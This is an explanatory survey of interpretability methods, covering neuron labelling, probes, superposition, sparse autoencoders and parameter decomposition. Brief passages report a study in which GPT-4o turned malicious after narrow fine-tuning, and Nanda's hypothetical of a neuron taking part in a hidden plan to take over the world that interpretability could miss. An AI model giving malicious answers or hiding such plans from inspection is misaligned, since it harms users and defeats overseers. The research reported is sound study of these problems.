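As the curve detectors showed, reading weights depends on knowing what each unit responds to. Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation* that researchers hoped to learn this one neuron at a time because each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, so a single neuron might represent a variable that means something to people. The second hidden unit in network B does represent such a variable, since it is on exactly when the inputs total more than one. In a large network, researchers have to work out what a neuron responds to from its activations.

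### The inputs that excite a neuron most

The simplest method is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* did this with CLIP, a vision system. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. Most neurons in one version of CLIP were easy to interpret in this way.

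These *dataset examples* can show only what is in the collection. If every photograph of a dog's snout also shows its eyes, the photographs can't tell us which of the two excites the neuron. *Feature visualisation* constructs an input instead. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the input along the gradient of the neuron's activation, looking for

x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for input x, and R(x) is a penalty on inputs that look unnatural. Simonyan and colleagues, who applied the idea to class scores, used R(x) = λ‖x‖², which penalises large pixel values. Without some limit, we could raise a single ReLU unit's activation forever by making the input larger. Later versions also favour smooth images, because otherwise the search tends to find a fine speckle that activates the neuron but means nothing to a viewer. The resulting image therefore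 depends on the penalty as well as the neuron.

With λ = ¼, the best input is (2, −2) for A's first hidden unit and (−2, 2) for its second, which correctly shows that each unit compares the two inputs. For B, the best input is (2, 2) for both hidden units, although one outputs the sum of the inputs and the other outputs only the amount by which that sum exceeds 1. The units differ in their thresholds, and an input far above both thresholds can't show this difference. Dataset examples have the same problem here, because (1, 1) is the binary input that activates both units most.

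### Network Dissection

Somebody still has to look at the pictures and name what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the naming in *Network Dissection* (2017), using a collection of photographs in which people had marked where some 1,200 concepts appeared, such as dogs, wheels, wood and the colour red. The method treats each feature map of a convolutional network as one neuron and finds the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the photograph, marks the area above this threshold, and compares it with the area that people marked for a concept:

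score = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area)

The pixel counts cover the whole collection. The neuron gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if its score is above 0.04.

This is a lenient requirement. Two areas of equal size reach 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their pixels, so most of a "dog detector's" strong activations may fall on something other than dogs. A score of 0.04 is still far above chance, since two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the collection would score about 0.0025. The list of concepts is a more serious limit, because a neuron that detects a shape missing from the list may get the name of an object that often has that shape.

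Bau, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether neurons are a natural unit to study. They replaced a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them by rotating the axes of the activation space. A rotation loses no information, but the number of concepts with a detector fell steeply. In language models the effect seems to be much weaker. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues paired units in different models by how similarly they responded to sentences. On new sentences, the average correlation between paired units was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. This small drop occurred in all 12 comparisons. Across their experiments, rotations chosen to give the best match generally beat the original axes, so the original axes match better across models than random ones but not as well as possible. Their units are coordinates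 of the state that one layer passes to the next, so the result is only indirect evidence about the neurons inside a layer.

### Labels that have to predict the activations

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another. The model they explained was GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps:

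1. GPT-4 read excerpts of text on which the neuron fired strongly, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some other excerpts, and predicted the activation at each token.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The correlation between them was the description's score.

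The second step makes the label a testable claim about behaviour, unlike a caption under a row of pictures. But we can't tell from a high score why the neuron fires or how its firing affects the output, and the score applies only to the kind of text the researchers tested. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the field turned away from neurons partly because automatic explanations often fitted poorly and explanations changed when the dataset did.

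### Probes and control tasks

A probe tests whether a property the researcher has chosen can be read from a whole layer. We record the layer's activations on labelled inputs, train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on other inputs. A linear probe computes v·h + c, where h is the list of activations and v and c are constants set by training, and predicts that the property is present when the result is positive.

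Suppose the inputs are binary and a probe has to detect whether both are on. In B, the hidden activations are 2 and 1 when both inputs are on, and the second activation, h2, is 0 in the three other cases. The rule "h2 is above 0.5" is therefore always correct. A's hidden activations are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no probe, however powerful, can tell these two cases apart. A probe on A can get at most three of the four inputs right, and one that always answers "no" does equally well.

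In B, the output depends on the activation that the probe reads, but this isn't always the case. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to A, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with an output weight of 0. A probe can read the same property perfectly from this unit, although the unit never affects A's output. Both probes are 100% accurate, so we can't tell from their accuracy which network uses the information. There is no particular reason for training to remove harmless information, so we should expect large networks to contain a lot of it.

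A probe may also succeed because the probe itself has learned the property. There are 16 ways to label the four binary inputs "yes" or "no", most of them meaningless. A linear probe on B's hidden layer can fit 8 of these labellings perfectly. The other 8 give different labels to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which produce the same activations, so the probe gets only three of the four inputs right. Its average accuracy over all 16 labellings is 87.5%, which makes 100% on "both inputs are on" less impressive.

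Hewitt and Liang turned this comparison into a standard check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). One of their real tasks was to predict each word's part of speech. In the matching *control task*, every word in the vocabulary received a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags contain no grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

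| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good in the first column but differ in the second. The small network could memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Even high selectivity doesn't show that ELMo uses the information the probe reads, because the extra unit in A would support a selective probe too.

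Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, took a similar precaution with single neurons. The study looked for neurons that respond to parts of the Python programming language, such as the "for" loop. Wilam generated one set of prompts with real loops and another where the word "for" appears outside a loop, for instance in a comment, and subtracted each neuron's average response to the second set from its average response to the first. This difference was divided by the neuron's normal spread on ordinary code, so a value of 2 means that the neuron responds more strongly to the loop than to the word alone by twice that spread. Wilam then repeated the comparison with the labels of the two sets shuffled, and again between two halves of the same set. If either gave a result about as strong as the real one, Wilam reported nothing for that construct. This happened for 19 of the 188 constructs.

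### Superposition

Some neurons, called *polysemantic*, respond to several things with no obvious connection. The best-known example, in the photograph classifier InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a possible cause. The *superposition* hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across several neurons and letting the directions overlap.

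Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features by multiplying each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adding the results. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair of numbers by that feature's direction, term by term, and adding the two products. Finally, a ReLU sets negative values to zero.

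| Feature strengths | Stored in the two neurons | Readout | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the overlap adds −0.5 to the readouts of the other two. The ReLU removes these negative values, so the readout is exact. If two features are equally active, interference halves both readouts. If one is at most half as active as the other, its readout is zero. If all three are equally active, all the readouts are zero.

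Storing more features than a network has dimensions works better when features are rarely active together. If three features are each active independently on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and restore lists of features, and the networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare enough.

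Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3, although the geometry doesn't require those features to be related. If real networks work like this, a list of everything that excites a neuron will look like an arbitrary mixture, and researchers have to find the feature directions before they can interpret anything. The belief that they do is the main reason researchers train *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite activations as sums of features from a large learned list.

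Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. For example, one neuron could store the sum of two features and another could store their difference. Each neuron would respond to both features, but the features' directions would be at right angles, so the features wouldn't interfere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two other ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition.

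### Are the neurons already clean?

Nick Cammarata, who worked on both the curve detectors and the GPT-2 XL labels, also helped find the early examples of superposition. In October 2026 he said the field had misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that most neurons have one main function and that researchers can study them without first training a second model to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis.

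The essay's most famous example is the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata looked again at the images that excite it, searched for a common feature, and concluded that it detects V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. A common feature is easy to find after the fact, but this one also fits other images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it fires for the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit it. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The earlier description was therefore incomplete, and people who thought the mixture was arbitrary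 were probably wrong.

A second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons and be stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If superposition were the cause, with the network packing features together because they rarely occur at the same time, the features in one neuron should usually be unrelated, whereas recursive generalisation should leave a connection that we can trace. In a passage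 of the essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, one neuron in a large language model responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words.

Part of the essay's evidence comes from networks that Cammarata trained himself. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained networks of the same size on the same data with a more modern architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also retrained the original architecture, watched its least interpretable neurons develop, and says that they spread to related features. But some of the older evidence still needs an explanation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders could split some of the network's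 polysemantic neurons into simpler features. This doesn't settle which account is right, because the same method could also split a neuron that had spread to several related features.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. Poles come from the way such neurons work. A neuron in this kind of model computes

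activation = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

where g and u are two lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor, the gate, mostly decides whether the neuron is on, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the model's running state, so a negative activation pushes in the opposite direction from a positive one. The positive and negative ends are the two poles, and the audit counts them separately. A neuron with a different job at each pole can therefore count as two clean poles. And if 90% of poles had one job, independently of each other, only 81% of neurons would have one job at both ends.

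Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. His neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because his tool checked only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

### From 1.7% to 70%

Cammarata's essay says that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". Hindustan Times reports that he now believes that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in the same model, GPT-2 XL, have just one main meaning. Apart from the model, most of what matters to the comparison has changed.

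The 1.7% is the share of all 307,200 neurons whose automatic description scored above 0.7, meaning the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation in the activations. This measure was generous because the test excerpts included text on which the neuron fired strongly. When only random text was used, about 0.2% of neurons passed. The 70% is the share of neurons that appear to have one main meaning, while the 1.7% also depended on whether GPT-4 could describe the neuron accurately and use that description to predict its activation at every token.

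The criteria can give different results for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on the last word of "do it yourself", and its description is "the phrase 'do it yourself'". In a ten-word passage that contains the phrase once, a simulator might predict activity on all three words of the phrase. Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.51 with the real activations, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test even though it has one clear meaning.

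Conversely, an incomplete description can score well. Suppose a neuron fires equally on 11 words out of 100, ten about boats and one about tax law. A description that mentions only boats, and perfectly predicts the neuron's response to those ten words, scores 0.95 and passes easily.

Sampling error from choosing 500 neurons would move the new figure by only about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the gap. Better tools probably explain some of it, since Cammarata worked with AI tools far more capable than GPT-4. To find out how much, someone would have to score the new descriptions by the 2023 procedure, or apply the new standard of "one main meaning" to neurons that failed in 2023. Mowshowitz also warns that the move from 1.7% to about 90% for language models isn't a like-for-like comparison. The second figure also comes from a different model and counts poles.

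### Nanda's objections and the technical paper

Several OpenAI employees praised the essay extravagantly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had also been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

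Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and some of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection is reasonable, since "iy" and "do it yourself" seem to share a meaning only if you know how the neuron developed. If loose enough connections count, almost any neuron could be said to have a single meaning.

Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and offers a stricter definition. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier parts of the network drive each firing of a neuron and which later parts use it, then group firings that work in the same way into *modes*. This definition relies less on whether a reader finds two topics similar. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons really are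 polysemantic. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't confirm the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, judged neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but its effect is the same in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron that adds one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another would not count towards this figure.

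Nanda's second worry is about completeness. Researchers may correctly explain part of a neuron's behaviour and still have no good way to rule out that it does something else as well. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Someone could miss the plan even after correctly describing both the neuron and the representation of socks.

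The technical paper's tests are not designed to rule this out. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations of one type of neuron on every pass, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That is good evidence that strong activations account for most of these neurons' effect on the model's predictions, but an average can hide a large effect on rare inputs. A judge given a neuron's description could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado could do well on this test.

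Two of their other tests are more demanding. In one, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. In the other, they used the descriptions to write new text, whereas Cammarata's V-shape example only had to fit existing images. The new text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

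Nanda also argues, according to Head Topics, that researchers have to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Tigges and colleagues partly do this when they define modes by a neuron's connections. But even a perfect description of what each neuron represents would leave most of the computation unexplained. For example, we could know that B's hidden units give a total and an excess without knowing that the output subtracts the excess twice.

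Neurons can be useful even while these questions are unsettled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

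## Breaking activations and weights into readable parts

Researchers who doubt that neurons are the right parts of a network to study have looked for better ones. Some train sparse autoencoders on the network's activations. Others split the weights into pieces, or train networks with so few connections that people can follow them one by one. These methods all produce parts that look meaningful, but it is often hard to tell whether a part was already in the network or was introduced by the method.

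### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. If h is the list of activations at some layer, an encoder gives every feature a strength, and a decoder adds the features back together:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and z holds the strengths. Training lowers

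‖h − ĥ‖² + α·Σ zᵢ

so that ĥ is a good copy of h while most strengths are 0. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths. The list of features is usually many times longer than the list of activations, to allow for superposition.

The penalty on strengths can make an autoencoder learn extra features. The earlier example of superposition stored three features in two neurons, with directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d3 = (−0.5, −0.87). When features 1 and 2 are both on at full strength, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can describe this state as d1 plus d2, with a total strength of 2. If it has room for a fourth feature, it can also learn the direction d4 = (0.5, 0.87) and describe the same state with a strength of 1. The copy is just as good and the penalty is half as large, so training will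 favour d4 if the pair occurs often enough, even though the pair was not one of the three features we used to build the example.

Once the autoencoder is trained, a language model describes each feature from the passages that activate it most, as GPT-4 did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. That project tested descriptions by using them to predict the activation at every token. This takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use tests that need less. In *detection*, a language model receives the description and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activated the feature. A high score is evidence that the description matches when the feature activates, but it doesn't show that the network uses the feature, because the autoencoder computed it, not the network.

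### From 512 neurons to production models

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and co-authors, 2023), from Anthropic, applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder found more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. In larger autoencoders, some features split into several narrower ones, an effect called *feature splitting*.

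Within a year, researchers had applied the method to commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and co-authors, 2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. One of Claude's features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect Claude's answers, although the strength was far outside the normal range. The Claude autoencoders also reproduced the activations imperfectly, accounting for at least 65% of their variation.

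A *transcoder* is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, again using a few active features. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, while an autoencoder only describes the activations at one point. A *cross-layer* transcoder predicts the outputs of several layers at once. Researchers link transcoder features into attribution graphs, which trace an answer back to the input. But a transcoder is a substitute for the layer and can reach the right output through different steps than the layer uses.

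### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size they trained autoencoders on the ordinary model and on three random versions:

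- the model as it was before any training;
- the model with every weight redrawn at random;
- the same, but keeping the trained weights that turn words into numbers and back.

As a control, the researchers fed the trained model new random numbers in place of each word, even when a word repeated. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used a 70-billion-weight Llama model to describe the features and do the fuzzing test.

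In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. The autoencoder also often copied the activations about equally well for both versions.

A likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to a given word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model, one feature activated on the word "papers". Such a feature is easy to describe and predict, but it reflects the input text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. Features responded to more words in later layers of the trained model, but not in later layers of the random versions. So trained models do seem to have more abstract features, though the average score doesn't show this difference.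 Researchers therefore need to compare with a random network before concluding from a high score that the network learned a feature. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

### Changing the seed

If features belong to the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in the *seed* that sets their random starting weights. They matched the two sets of features as closely as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction). The autoencoders shared 42% of about 33,000 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3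 8B. Even with nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no partner in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the second autoencoder responded to fragments of foreign words. A readable feature therefore may not appear in another autoencoder. The older design, which penalizes feature strengths, produced matching features across seeds more often than TopK did.

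Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but this isn't comparable with the figures above, because the model was different and only the decoder directions had to match. Many features appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group appeared in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

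The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. This region may therefore be a property of the network, even though the features that divide it up depend on the seed and different divisions may be equally valid.

A feature that disappears when the seed changes is a poor candidate for a part of the network, but stability alone isn't enough evidence that a feature is one. The invented feature d4 would probably reappear under many seeds, since every run has the same penalty and the same data. A feature for "papers" might well be stable in a random network.

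### Weak results on practical tasks

Autoencoders with partly arbitrary features could still be useful in practice. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and co-authors, March 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and new kinds. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature failed to fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new ones. Autoencoders adapted to chat data closed about half of that gap. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

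*AxBench* (Wu and co-authors, 2025) tested autoencoder features and other methods on two tasks, using Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The first task was to detect whether a text contained a given concept. Autoencoder features scored about 0.70 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple direction, found by subtracting the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, scored about 0.94. The second task was to steer the model towards the concept while keeping its answer fluent and relevant. On a scale from 0 to 2, autoencoder features scored about 0.17, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89.

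Part of the failure comes from how the feature was chosen. AxBench normally used the feature whose automatic label matched the concept. When the researchers instead chose the feature that best separated labelled examples, detection rose to about 0.92, so the labels seem to have caused most of the detection gap. Steering did not improve. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers a possible reason: a feature that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. After discarding features with little effect, Arad and colleagues reported steering scores two to three times as high, close to those of some methods trained on labelled examples.

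A second reply is that in both studies the concept was known in advance. If we have labelled examples of harmful requests, we can train a probe to detect them, and it would be surprising if a general list of features did better. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng and co-authors, 2025) argues that autoencoders are valuable when nobody knows what to look for. The DeepMind team itself found them helpful for noticing accidental patterns in its datasets.

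In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and co-authors, 2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one narrow area, and it began to give malicious answers in unrelated ones. They compared its autoencoder features before and after this training and found that one had become much more active. In ordinary text, this feature responded mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original model produced malicious answers, and turning it down in the retrained model reduced them. The autoencoder let the researchers find this feature without guessing beforehand that such characters were relevant. They could then test its role by intervention, just as anyone could check LIME's result about "Posting" by counting words.

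### Splitting the weights themselves

*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which writes all of a network's weights θ as a sum of components:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a full set of weights, as large as the network. Training lowers three losses:

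- **Faithfulness:** the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality:** for each input, gradients pick out the k components that seem to matter most. A network made of only those should give the original output.
- **Simplicity:** a penalty on components that spread over many layers or many directions.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But storing the components takes many times as much memory as the network itself, researchers have to choose k, and gradient-based estimates of what matters can be wrong, as they were for heat maps.

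*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used smaller pieces, each belonging to one weight matrix. Each piece is *rank-one*, meaning it reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output. A small trained function predicts each piece's *causal importance* g for the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays unchanged, while a piece with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1.

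The method uses four losses. The first penalizes any difference between the sum of the pieces and the weights. The second and third penalize changes in the output when the random scaling is applied to every layer at once and to one layer at a time. The fourth is the sum of the importances, each raised to some power, which pushes them towards 0. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this only on toy networks.

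Network A's hidden layer has the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a single rank-one piece covers both units. This piece compares the inputs by computing x1 − x2, then adds the result to the first unit and subtracts it from the second. Network B's hidden layer also needs only one piece, which counts the inputs by computing x1 + x2.

We could also cut A's piece in two, with one half for each hidden unit. At (0.9, 0.2) the second unit is off, so we can scale its half by anything from 0 to 1 without changing the output. Whether we cut or not, every input with x1 ≠ x2 needs exactly one piece. Each of the four losses is therefore the same either way, so Stochastic Parameter Decomposition gives no basis for choosing between the two decompositions.

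### A whole language model in pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the successor, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which does favor some decompositions over others because it adds a penalty on how often a piece is important. The penalty multiplies each importance by log₂(1 + the piece's total importance over the batch). Suppose x1 is larger on 500 inputs and x2 on another 500. The penalty per input is log₂(1,001), or about 9.97, if A's weights stay in a single piece, and log₂(501), or about 8.97, if they are split into two halves. VPD would therefore split A's weights. It would leave B's whole because B's first unit is on for nearly every input, so splitting would only add a second piece to many of them.

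The other main change is that VPD, as well as scaling the supposedly unimportant pieces at random, searches for the scaling that does the most harm. When two pieces cancel each other, removing both may be harmless even though removing only one is not, and random scaling may seldom produce the damaging combination. VPD's five losses cover the output under random scaling, the output under the most harmful scaling it finds, the number of important pieces, how often each is important, and the remainder between the pieces and the real weights.

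The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the weights that turn words into numbers and back, so the pieces cover about 28 million weights. There were 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were needed for each token. Many had a recognisable function. One responded to the word "it". Another helped several attention heads attend to the preceding words, and removing it weakened that attention in all of them, so this function was shared across heads.

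To see how much the pieces miss, we can run the model on them and compare its prediction error with the original's. The last column gives the share of the original training that would have produced an equally good model:

| Pieces left on | Prediction error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
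| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of the training, though it looks small. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which gave 10% when it replaced one layer, but they warn that the two models may not be comparable. In the adversarial test, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. The "unimportant" pieces are therefore unimportant under random scaling but not under an adversarial search. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

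The best evidence that VPD's pieces belong to the network is that their number barely changes when VPD has more capacity. Across an eightfold range of capacity, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a slightly stricter count), while transcoders used nearly all the capacity they had. The random and adversarial scaling explain the difference. If VPD created a narrow piece that overlapped with others, the scaling would sometimes turn them all on together, and their sum would be too large. The stable count shows that VPD doesn't split pieces merely because it has spare capacity, though it doesn't prove that each run finds the same pieces.

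The comparison with transcoders was otherwise mixed. With each method's standard training, VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same goal, although the transcoders then did badly on goals they hadn't been trained for. In a test where a language model had to pick the odd example out, VPD's parts did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored weak importances.

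### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained sparse transformers on Python code instead of taking a finished network apart. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to 0. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation.

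One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. The first layer of neurons reads the opening mark and writes two numbers into the model's running state. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quote. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string has to close, an attention head compares a constant query with keys made from the quote detector. It therefore attends to the opening mark.
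3. The head copies the second number from there to the current position. A positive number makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative number a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone reading the weights without a task in mind would have only 32 more to consider. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary *dense* model that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuits severely damaged performance.

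Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The model determines how many square brackets should close a list by detecting opening brackets and averaging the detector's output over the whole text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, but one with two in 40 tokens averages 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a flat list with one in 10. The model should therefore close long nested lists as if they were flat, and it did, even with all its parts switched on. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

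*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison.

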